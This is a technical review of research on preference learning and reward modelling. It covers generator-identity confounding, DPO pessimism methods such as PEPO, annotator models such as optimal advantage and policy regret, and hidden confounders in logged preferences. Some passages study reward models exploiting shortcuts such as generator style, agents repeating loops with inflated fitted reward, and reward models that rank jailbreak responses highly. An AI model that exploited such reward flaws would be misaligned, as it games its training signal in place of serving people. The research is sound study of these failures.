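In the extreme case, most differences between responses in a dataset follow from which model produced them. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in three existing collections of human preferences between AI-generated videos. They built a predictor that never sees the videos. For each pair, it picks the video whose generator beat the other more often in the rest of the data.

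| Collection | Generators | Labels predicted from the two generators' identities | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 66.2% |

Only a few reward models match or beat the predictor on two of the collections, and on VBench-2.0 all of them fall well short of it.

Better generators make better videos, so annotators could prefer their videos without being biased. But a reward model can then score well by recognising a generator's style, without assessing the motion or the match to the prompt.

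It is less clear whether reward models do this. Li and colleagues point to VideoReward, a model trained on human comparisons. It implies a 41% win rate for the generator CogVideo on VBench-2.0, which is close to CogVideo's 45% in VideoReward's training data and far from the 28% that people gave it on VBench-2.0. VideoReward also overrated the other generator it had seen in training and underrated the two it had not. But there are only four generators, and the researchers calculate that this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

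Another test holds the generator fixed by comparing a video with a version whose six segments have been reordered. Human raters preferred the original every time, while the best of the nine reward models chose it 60.8% of the time. A reward model's rank on existing preference datasets did not predict its rank on this test. Generator identity is probably not the only cause of the low scores, because general-purpose models not trained on these preferences also did poorly, with GPT-4.1 scoring 58.9%. Still, the results show that a reward model can do well on comparisons between generators while being almost insensitive to segment order, which people notice immediately.

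### Why such data can still improve a model

Some developers deliberately use the generator's identity as the label, as in the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) studied how well this works. They used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter language model, to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter model over responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without anyone judging the responses. The 3B model was about as capable as the model in training, and the 1.5B model was much weaker.

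The trained model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which uses much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the small models' pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave 62.9.

It helps to work out what a reward fitted to such data measures. Let $p_S(y \mid x)$ and $p_W(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the strong and weak models give to response $y$. If an analyst sees the two responses in random order, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first one, $y$, came from the strong model:

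$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_S(y \mid x)}{p_W(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_S(y' \mid x)}{p_W(y' \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of $\log (p_S/p_W)$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fitting recovers this reward up to a constant for each prompt. It measures how much more likely a response is under the strong model than under the weak one. Human preferences affect the reward only through the developer's assumption that the larger model is better.

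Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,(p_S/p_W)^{1/\beta}$. Training therefore moves the reference policy in the direction from the weak model to the strong one. This can improve the reference policy even if it is already better than both models, provided the direction is good.

A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues shows that preference training can amplify a difference between paired responses far beyond the level found in either one. Their starting model used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. They trained it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. Imitating the three-heading responses would have lowered the average to 4.4, but preference training raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. If larger models used both better arguments and more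 headings, training a model to prefer their responses over those of smaller models could amplify both.

Their theoretical explanation covers logistic regression, where the difference between the better and the worse teacher points, on average, towards the right answer. In high dimensions, the teachers' mistakes are mostly unrelated to the student's, so the student improves if training stops before it learns the teachers' mistakes. In practice, a gap in strength between the teachers is not always enough. Of 21 pairings of models from one family, two made the student worse, both with a 72B model's responses as the preferred ones and a 32B or 14B model's as the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that all these responses were far better than the student's own, and that training made good responses less likely along with bad ones.

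A preference dataset can still be useful when the label can be predicted from which model wrote each response, because a policy that stays close to its reference only needs to be pushed in a direction that is right on average. But benchmark gains from such a policy give little reason to trust the fitted reward on two responses from the same model, or after much heavier optimisation.

### What coverage guarantees promise

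Theorists measure gaps in a log by comparing what a policy would do with what the data contain. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ be the unknown distribution of logged responses and $\nu(x)$ the distribution of prompts. For a target policy $\pi^*$, the *single-policy concentrability coefficient* is

$$C^* = \sum_x \nu(x) \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The *all-policy* coefficient, $C^{\text{all}}$, is the largest value this expression takes for any policy at all.

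Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, which make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the log. For a policy that always gives the most common response, $C^*$ is $1/0.5 = 2$. For a policy that always gives the rarest, it is $1/0.01 = 100$, so $C^{\text{all}}$ is 100. If the third response never appears, $C^{\text{all}}$ is infinite, but $C^*$ for the first policy is still 2.

A guarantee that depends on $C^{\text{all}}$ is therefore useless for almost any real dataset. Ordinary RLHF and DPO have only this kind of guarantee, because they treat the fitted reward as correct everywhere. Among thousands of rare responses, a few will get high fitted rewards by chance, and training will favour them. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers a response's estimated reward when the data leave it uncertain. The guarantee can then depend on $C^*$ instead of $C^{\text{all}}$, and the learner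 can do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

Pessimistic methods can work without knowledge of the generating policies. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) fit a reward by maximum likelihood and keep every other reward that explains the labels almost as well. They score each policy by its smallest advantage over a reference distribution under any of these rewards, then choose the policy with the highest score. The reference is needed because labels determine only differences in reward, and the logged trajectories can fill this role. However, finding the highest-scoring policy is computationally hard in general.

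Zhan and colleagues prove that it is not enough in general for the data to cover each step of a trajectory separately. Even if the target policy takes every step at most twice as often as the data do, it may follow whole trajectories $2^H$ times as often, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is about a million times as often. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves that step-by-step coverage does suffice if rewards add up over steps and both trajectories in every pair come from one policy that chooses actions based only on the current state.

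Whether the log came from one policy or several can therefore determine whether the reward is learnable. For example, a robot might turn left or right twice, and its log might merge two policies, one that always turns left and one that always turns right. Each turn appears in half the data at each step, so step-by-step coverage is good, but the labels only compare two lefts with two rights. If two lefts are better by 1, left might be better by 2 at the first turn and worse by 1 at the second, which would make left then right the best route. Those values could also be swapped, which would make right then left the best route. More labels on the same log could not distinguish these cases. A single policy that tossed a coin at each turn would have the same frequencies at each step, but its log would include the mixed routes, and comparisons with those would show which is best. The missing routes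 are easy to see in this small example, but with long trajectories that never repeat, the analyst would need to know how many policies there were.

### Pessimism from an ensemble

Pessimism is harder to apply to DPO because there is no separate reward to lower. Two earlier methods, χ²PO and DPO+SFT, have single-policy guarantees, but these assume that the reference policy generated the data or that the data cover some known policy well. The first assumption fails for UltraFeedback, because its responses come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, which avoids both assumptions.

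PEPO first splits the comparisons into $L$ equal, non-overlapping parts and trains a separate copy of the model on each. It trains them with DPO but adds a positive number to the reward difference inside $\sigma$, so the same win rate implies a smaller difference. In the theoretical version, this number is smaller when there is more evidence. The estimated difference falls from 1.39 to 0.69 for a response that wins 8 of 10 comparisons, but only to 1.38 for one that wins 800 of 1,000.

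To answer a prompt, PEPO first corrects the copies' probabilities to put them on a common scale. It then takes the lowest probability that any copy gives each response and rescales these minimums to add up to one. Suppose there are two copies and no correction is needed. One gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The minimums are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to about 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. Compared with the average of the two copies, this shifts probability toward the first response, on which they most nearly agree.

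Nobody can list all possible responses to a prompt, so PEPO draws a response from one copy and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any copy assigns to it, divided by the probability the first copy assigns to it. It repeats this until it accepts a response. This takes longer when the copies disagree, so Barla and colleagues use a faster, token-by-token approximation in their larger experiments.

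Their theorem applies to the *tabular* case, with a finite list of prompts and responses and a separate value for each. Write $J$ for expected reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy, $N$ for the number of comparisons, $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the numbers of prompts and responses, and $R_{\max}$ for the largest possible reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

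$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{PEPO}}) \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{C^*\, e^{R_{\max}}\, |\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2 \log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and slower-growing factors. The important feature is that $C^*$ appears and $C^{\text{all}}$ does not, although PEPO never uses $\pi_{\text{data}}$. As a number, the bound is useless for text, because $|\mathcal{A}|$ counts every possible response. The theorem also needs many copies. With 1,000 prompts, 100 responses and $\delta = 0.05$, its formula for $L$ gives 67.

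In practice, two or three copies were enough. On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then got worse, while PEPO improved and then levelled off. The table shows each method's win rate against the starting model at that method's best epoch, measured on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark of response quality.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
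| Mistral, 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Adding more copies than necessary hurt the 7B models because each copy then had less data. These results are good for a method that needs no record of the policies, but the theorem cannot fully explain them because the experiments are far from meeting its conditions.

PEPO protects against errors that differ between parts of the data, but hidden confounding produces the same error in every part. Its theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, which rules out confounding. In the earlier example of medical experts and lay users, suppose that confounding inflates the estimated reward for jargon by 1 point. Three copies trained on separate thirds of the data will all have this bias. If random error in each copy has a standard deviation of 0.5, taking the lowest of the three estimates removes about 0.42 points on average,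 which happens to offset some of the bias. With a hundred times as much data, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 and taking the minimum removes only about 0.04 points. The three estimates would then be nearly identical, and the lowest would still be almost a full point too high on average.

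## When the label depends on the policy behind a trajectory

The policies dropped out of the likelihood because annotators judged only the two trajectories they saw. They no longer drop out if annotators also judge how the agent would have continued, since two agents can behave identically for two seconds and very differently afterwards.

### Three accounts of what annotators judge

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. Write $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the same quantities under the best possible policy. Researchers have proposed three scores that an annotator might, at least implicitly, give to a segment:

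| Account | Score of a segment |
|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ |
| Optimal advantage | $\sum_t \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big]$ |
| Policy regret, with its sign reversed | $\sum_t \big[Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big]$ |

In each account, the probability of a preference is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two segments' scores. The generating policy $\pi$ appears only in the last row.

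The literature uses "regret" for two of these. Knox and colleagues and *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) use it for the negative of optimal advantage. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* uses it only for the version that contains $\pi$, here called policy regret.

When actions have predictable results, a segment's optimal advantage equals its partial return plus the change in $V^*$ from its first state to its last. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. In one segment it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so an annotator who judges by partial return is indifferent. But the first segment ends in a state worth 2 points more than where it started, and the second in a state worth 2 points less. Their optimal advantages are therefore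 0 and −4, and an annotator who judges by optimal advantage picks the first segment 98% of the time.

Labels of this kind can also show which action is better when noiseless partial-return labels cannot. In the earlier gamble between a safe and a risky action, an annotator who judges by optimal advantage gives winning and losing the same score, because both follow from the same decision. That score is higher than the safe action's if the prize exceeds 10 and lower if the prize is less than 10. Knox and colleagues prove that if annotators judge this way, comparisons of all segments of a given length identify the best policies, with or without noise.

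### Opposite majorities for the same pair

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. One segment shows it turning left into a narrow shortcut, and the other shows it turning right into a wide corridor. Neither step earns an immediate reward. A skilled policy, which is also the best possible one, can expect 3 points after turning left and 1 after turning right. A clumsy policy often gets stuck in the shortcut, so it can expect −1 after turning left and 1 after turning right. If both segments in a pair come from the same policy, annotators choose the left turn this often:

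| What annotators judge | Both segments from the skilled policy | Both segments from the clumsy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 50% | 50% |
| Optimal advantage | 88% | 88% |
| Policy regret | 88% | 12% |

Suppose annotators judge policy regret, 80% of the pairs come from the clumsy policy, and nobody recorded which ones. In the pooled data, annotators prefer the left turn 27% of the time, which implies a reward difference of about −1. The difference is +2 for the skilled policy and −2 for the clumsy one, so the pooled estimate is wrong for both. A new policy trained on it would take the corridor, although a capable robot should take the shortcut. More labels would only make the 27% estimate more precise.

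In this example, a column of policy names would be enough to separate the two groups. The analyst could then see that the annotators agree about the task and that the robots differ in what they can do.

### What people have been found to judge

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and optimal advantage as models of human preferences. They taught people to play a delivery game on a grid, with every reward expressed in dollars, then asked them to compare short drives. They kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood the task. Each model predicted held-out answers using the true rewards, with only the scale fitted to the data. The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for optimal advantage, against 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a probability of roughly 54% under partial return and 57% under optimal advantage.

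The gap is modest, but another test supports it. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the drive that had improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help reward learning with partial return. Without that batch, the rewards learned with partial return produced policies worse than random driving.

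The study shows that people look beyond the end of a clip, but not that they consider who was driving. Neither account includes the driver, and the researchers did not vary what people knew about the driver.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a smaller robot study, showed five volunteers each segment's total reward above the animation as a tiebreaker. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the segment with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. This is evidence against partial return under the programmed reward. It does not favour either alternative, because a dislike of clumsy movement could be part of what people value.

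### Mistaking optimal advantage for reward

Most software for fitting rewards assumes that annotators judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if they judge by optimal advantage instead. The software fits a number to each step so that the sums explain the labels. These numbers therefore estimate the optimal advantage, but the analyst treats them as rewards.

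A perfect estimate of optimal advantage would do no harm, because the agent could act optimally by choosing the highest-scoring action at each step. The best action in every state would score 0, and every other action would score less. Optimal advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with $\Phi = V^*$.

Real estimates contain errors, and even small ones matter if the agent can return to an earlier state. If some loop has a total score even slightly above 0, an agent that maximises total score will repeat it forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop scores below 0, the agent will end the episode as soon as it can, even when it would do better to continue. Knox and colleagues compared maximising total score with taking the highest-scoring action at each step, in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the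 best loop's score predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

A partial remedy is to add steps with zero reward after the end of each episode and include them in the compared segments. This moves the best action's score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way to 0. Ordinary RLHF for language models largely avoids the problem because it treats each response as a complete task, so there are no later steps over which errors could accumulate.

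The analyst's only mistake here is misreading what the fitted function means. The generating policies still drop out of the likelihood, because optimal advantage depends on the environment and the annotator's goals, not on those policies.

### Adding the policy to the loss

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (PPL) starts from the possibility that annotators judge policy regret. In its example, two policies choose between states $s_1$ and $s_2$. State $s_2$ looks better in the data from a suboptimal policy, where it scores 10, but $s_1$ looks better in the data from the optimal policy, where it scores 20. An analyst who knows which policy produced which data can see that each policy has its own ranking, but one who treats all the data as optimal may blame randomness in the environment, the error noted earlier, and wrongly conclude that $s_2$ is better. The paper calls this *likelihood mismatch*.

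PPL corrects it using a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, with a coefficient $\alpha$ setting the size of the bonus. In that setting the optimal advantage of an action equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Hejna and colleagues had used this identity to train a policy directly on preferences, with no reward model, in a method called CPL. PPL adds a term for the generating policy:

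$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^*(s)=\alpha\Big[\log \pi^*(a\mid s)-\bar D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a)\Big].$$

The logarithm measures how likely the optimal policy is to take this action. $\bar D$ measures how much the generating policy differs from the optimal one at later steps. It is the expected sum, over those steps, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the two policies' action probabilities. If the generating policy is optimal, $\bar D$ is zero and the expression reduces to the one in CPL.

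Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives a score $S_\theta(s,a;\pi)$ for each step. The loss has the familiar form, except that each segment now comes with its own policy, $\pi^+$ or $\pi^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_i \log \sigma\Big(\sum_t S_\theta(s_t^+,a_t^+;\pi_i^+)-\sum_t S_\theta(s_t^-,a_t^-;\pi_i^-)\Big).$$

Computing $\bar D$ exactly would require rerunning the old policies from every step. PPL instead averages $\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big)$ over the next few steps of the logged segment. This requires the old policy's probability for each logged action, not just the policy's name.

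### How much the policy labels helped

The researchers tested PPL on six tasks for a simulated robot arm from a benchmark called MetaWorld. Their homogeneous data came from one policy per task, with a success rate of about 50%. The heterogeneous data added a policy that succeeded about 20% of the time. "Dense" datasets compare all pairs of segments, and "sparse" ones use each segment in a single comparison. These are success rates averaged over the six tasks:

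| Data | PPL | CPL | Fit a reward, then train on it | Imitate preferred segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous, dense | 68% | 51% | 63% | 58% |
| Homogeneous, sparse | 72% | 51% | 69% | 55% |
| Heterogeneous, dense | 57% | 34% | 52% | 43% |
| Heterogeneous, sparse | 66% | 40% | 58% | 44% |

PPL has the best average on every dataset, though it wins only 14 of the 24 individual comparisons. On the door-opening task, the method that fits a reward first does better than PPL on all four datasets.

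PPL's lead over CPL is a poor measure of how much policy labels help. PPL leads by 17 to 21 points even when all the data come from one policy, and mixing in a second policy adds only 5 or 6 points. PPL should have some lead with a single policy, since that policy was far from optimal. But CPL also did worse than plain imitation on all four datasets, which suggests that something else about these data hurt it. The two methods performed about equally on the datasets that Hejna and colleagues built for CPL.

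A more direct test removes the policy labels. The researchers had generated the segments themselves, so they could look up the true action probabilities. For logs without that information, they propose treating each segment as if its policy was certain to take the logged actions. On homogeneous data, this substitute performed only slightly worse than the true labels, so most of PPL's lead there did not depend on knowing the policy. On heterogeneous data, it performed much worse, which is the paper's best evidence that recording the policies is useful.

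All the preferences came from a trained critic, a network that estimates future reward, rather than from people. The critic labelled 64-step segments by their estimated regret. The researchers took it from an agent with a 100% success rate, so it would normally estimate what that agent could achieve from each state, not what the 20% policy could. The preference labels may therefore have been closer to optimal advantage than to policy regret. If so, the gain from the true policy labels would need another explanation.

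In text, the record has mattered less so far. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapted PPL and saved the token probabilities of the four models that wrote their responses. They then compared training with the saved probabilities against training with the same pretence of certainty. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length:

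| Model trained | Saved probabilities | Pretended certainty | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 36.6% | 35.0% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 55.1% | 51.7% | 32.9% |

For both models, assuming certainty did slightly better than using the saved probabilities on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All the mathematics training solutions came from a single model, and the label recorded only whether the answer was correct, so the generating policy could not have influenced the label for a given solution. Both versions beat DPO, so the new loss can help for reasons unrelated to policy-dependent judgement.

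### Whether an annotator can know the policy

Policy regret is hard for an annotator to judge. To assess the left turn in the junction example, they need to know how well this particular robot handles narrow spaces, and a clip that ends at the turn does not show this.

An annotator who doesn't know which policy produced the clip can only average over the policies that might have. Someone who thinks the skilled and clumsy robots are equally likely would value the left turn at $(3-1)/2 = 1$, the same as the right turn, and would choose each half the time. Their choices wouldn't depend on which robot was really in the clip, so here too the policy's name adds nothing to a complete log.

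The policy mix could still affect the labels indirectly by shaping what annotators expect. After a week of watching mostly clumsy robots, an annotator might think a robot is 80% likely to be clumsy. They would then value the left turn at −0.2 and choose it only 23% of the time.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people judge a segment by adding up its rewards and then adding their own estimate of the reward that will follow. It shows that a learner can still infer their goals whatever those beliefs are. If both segments start in the same state and the estimate depends only on where each segment ends, for example, the estimate acts like potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the estimate changes with the agent, no single shaping function fits all the labels.

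Annotators are more likely to know the policy when they watch it for a long time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) studies people who train an agent while watching it learn, and models their feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Under this model, the same action earns less praise as the agent improves. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that this model fits observed feedback better than a fixed reward does. However, these trainers were rating one agent they knew well, which is a different task from comparing clips from unknown agents.

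Knowing the source can have the same effect, because an annotator who sees a model's name or has steered the robot can use knowledge that isn't in the clip. A clip can also reveal how competent the agent is. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a score between partial return and regret, argues that viewers can learn enough from a segment to extrapolate to later states and actions. Viewers probably can predict a fall from a staggering walk, but that evidence is in the clip, so the analyst has it too.

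Annotators who watch the agent continue past the end of the logged segment don't need to guess, but their labels then depend on footage missing from the log, and the policy's identity helps predict what that footage showed. Storing the full footage would remove the problem. It would also expose an oddity in the policy-regret formula, which scores the clumsy robot's left turn using the average of −1 even when the annotator has just watched the robot happen to get through the shortcut.

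A label most clearly depends on a policy when the annotator is a program. Kim and colleagues describe systems that label a step in a mathematical solution by having a model finish the solution many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. From the same step, a strong model might reach the right answer 80% of the time and a weak one 10%. The label therefore depends on the model that finishes the solution, which may not be the one that wrote the step.

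Policy regret is thus a doubtful description of human labels when annotators judge short, anonymous clips or complete responses. An annotator may also lack information that the policy used, such as a sensor reading, which causes a different kind of bias.

### Instructions change the answer

The wording of the question and the training that annotators receive also affect which account fits. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran randomised experiments with the delivery game, trying to move people towards partial return or optimal advantage:

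| Intervention | People per group | Moved labels towards partial return? | Moved labels towards optimal advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score beside each segment | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no statistically significant difference. One reason may be that people already lean towards optimal advantage. In the two-game experiment, optimal advantage described the preferences of untrained people better than partial return described those of people trained to use it. The people trained in optimal advantage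 reported more trouble concentrating, so fatigue may explain why their training did not carry over.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would consider where the van had ended up, including any good or bad luck. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards optimal advantage, which ignores luck.

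Labels that fit the assumed preference model better do not always produce a better reward. Teaching people to judge by partial return made their answers conform to that model, but rewards fitted to those answers led to good policies less often than rewards fitted to untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to what partial-return labels cannot identify.

An analyst who merges two datasets may therefore find different labels for the same pair, even though the annotators had the same goals and judged the same policies. Without a record of the questions and training, the analyst could easily blame the difference on the policies.

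## Hidden information that shapes both the trajectories and the labels

The reward can remain unidentified even with a complete record of the generating policies if both the policies' actions and the annotators' labels depended on information missing from the log.

Suppose annotators watch two videos of a car taking the same bend in the same weather, once fast and once slowly. The log keeps the speed and steering but not the weather. The road is dry or wet with equal chance. Annotators prefer fast to slow 90% of the time when the road is dry and 20% of the time when it is wet, an average of 55%. But the policies try the bend at speed mostly on dry roads, so the pair enters the log with probability 0.8 when dry and 0.2 when wet. Dry roads therefore account for 80% of the logged pairs, and the share of labels favouring fast driving is

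$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76.$$

Applying the inverse of $\sigma$ to the logged preference rate gives a reward difference of 1.15, while the true average of 55% gives 0.20. Both favour fast driving, but the error could easily change a decision. If driving fast used extra fuel worth 0.5 in reward, slow driving would be better on average, but the fitted reward would still favour fast driving. The error can also reverse the ranking. If annotators preferred fast driving only 5% of the time on wet roads, the true average would be 47.5%, but the log would show 73%.

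### Two worlds with the same data

The analyst cannot detect the problem from the log. Imagine other annotators, who prefer fast driving 76% of the time in any weather:

| | Annotators who react to the weather | Annotators who ignore the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer fast on a dry road | 90% | 76% |
| Prefer fast on a wet road | 20% | 76% |
| Chance that the pair enters the log | 50% | 50% |
| Prefer fast, among logged pairs | 76% | 76% |
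| Prefer fast, averaged over all weather | 55% | 76% |

The log has the same probability distribution in both worlds, so no statistical method can distinguish them, however large the sample. An experiment that showed the pair in randomly chosen weather could, because fast driving would win 55% of the time in one world and 76% in the other.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for users who misperceive outcomes. Their user repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the picks. If the user mistakes 20% of failures for successes, an option that works half the time seems to work 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really works 60% of the time would behave exactly the same way, so the observer cannot do better than guessing which user they are watching.

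Intervention can help here too, but it has to suit the bias. If users discount failures of options they already trust, the observer can make a trusted option fail repeatedly, and biased users will stay with it after unbiased users have dropped it. This test can't distinguish unbiased users from those who overlook some successes but recognise every failure, because both groups notice the forced failures.

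### When the policy's name can replace the weather

Suppose one policy drives only on dry roads and another only on wet ones. If the log includes their names, the analyst will find that fast driving wins 90% of the dry-road policy's pairs and 20% of the wet-road policy's. Annotators who ignore the weather would give 76% for both, so the names are enough to separate the two worlds. To recover the overall average, the analyst weights each policy $g$ by how often its weather occurs:

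$$\sum_g P(g)\, P(\text{fast preferred} \mid \text{pair}, g) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55.$$

These weights have to come from outside the log, for example from weather records, because dry roads are overrepresented in it.

A weaker link between policy and weather partly corrects the estimate. If one policy drives on 90% of dry days and 10% of wet days, and the other drives on the rest, their results are 88% and 42%. The weighted average is 65%, which is closer to 55% than the original 76% but still too high.

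The names do not help at all if every policy has its own rain sensor and reacts to it in the same way. Each policy then produces the pair with probability 0.8 on dry roads and 0.2 on wet ones, and fast driving wins 76% of the pairs from each. Access to the policies' code would not settle the matter either. By running them in a simulator, the analyst could learn that 80% of the logged pairs came from dry roads. But with $a$ and $b$ for the preference on dry and wet roads, that only gives

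$$0.8a + 0.2b = 0.76,$$

which both worlds satisfy.

A second policy that reacts differently to the weather can provide the missing equation. Suppose it is less cautious in the rain, so that only 60% of its pairs come from dry roads, and fast driving wins 62% of all its pairs. Then $0.6a + 0.4b = 0.62$, and the two equations together give $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$. This calculation requires knowing which policy produced each pair, measuring how each policy reacts to the weather, and having annotators judge both policies' driving by the same standard. The policies must also differ enough in their reactions. If their dry-road shares were 80% and 78%, fast driving's win rates would differ by only 1.4 points, and small errors in either rate would cause large errors in $a$ and $b$.

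The policy's name is much like an *instrumental variable* here: it changes which behaviour occurs and affects the outcome only through that behaviour. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses such variables to learn from logs when the effects of an agent's actions cannot be identified even from its full recorded history.

### Hidden information that affects only the labels

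If the log included the pair equally often in all weather, fast driving would win 55% of the time, which is the correct average. The weather would still influence the labels, but it would no longer be a confounder.

Even without confounding, mixing people with different tastes can distort the size of a fitted reward difference, as in the earlier 63% example. It can also rank the option with the lower average value higher, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college applications, and most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value this information at −1 and 20% value it at +20. Its average value is +3.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so responses that include it get a lower fitted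 reward.

If every pair of alternatives is equally likely to appear, the fitted reward ranks the alternatives by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons each one wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, because a choice does not show how much it mattered to the person choosing.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran their main test on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful response higher for 4% of prompts, and one trained on both halves did so for 25%. They reduced the 25% to 13% by fitting a range of possible rewards to each response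 and scoring it near the bottom of its range.

This method can detect disagreement about a response, but it can't show whether the people in the data are representative. The prompts in HH-RLHF also differ between the two halves, so the annotator's aim is linked to both the text and the label.

### Users who judge answers to their own prompts

That link arises when people judge answers to their own prompts, as in the earlier example of medical experts and lay users. *compar:IA* (2026) describes one such source, a French government website where users ask open-ended questions and vote between two models' responses. The paper lists response speed as a possible influence on the votes. The text of an answer does not show how long the user waited, but the model's name might give an analyst some idea.

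Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF to measure how well reward models perform when users' aims are correlated with their prompts. Their simulated users wanted either helpful or harmless answers. The parameter $\rho$ was the probability that a user's prompt came from the half of the dataset matching that user's aim. At $\rho = 0.5$ the aim and the type of prompt are unrelated, and at $\rho = 1$ they always match, as in the original data. For mismatched cases, they took labels from a version of the dataset to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic judgements of each half by the other half's standard.

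They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons at each value of $\rho$:

- The base model receives the user's aim as an extra input alongside a numerical summary of the text.
- The multihead model processes the text without the aim, then uses a separate output network for each aim.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the aim from the processed text. Training pushes the rest of the model to make this guess harder, so that it relies less on the type of prompt.

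The table shows their accuracy on new comparisons. In the mismatched comparisons, a user with one aim judges responses to a prompt from the other half.

| $\rho$ in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
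| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

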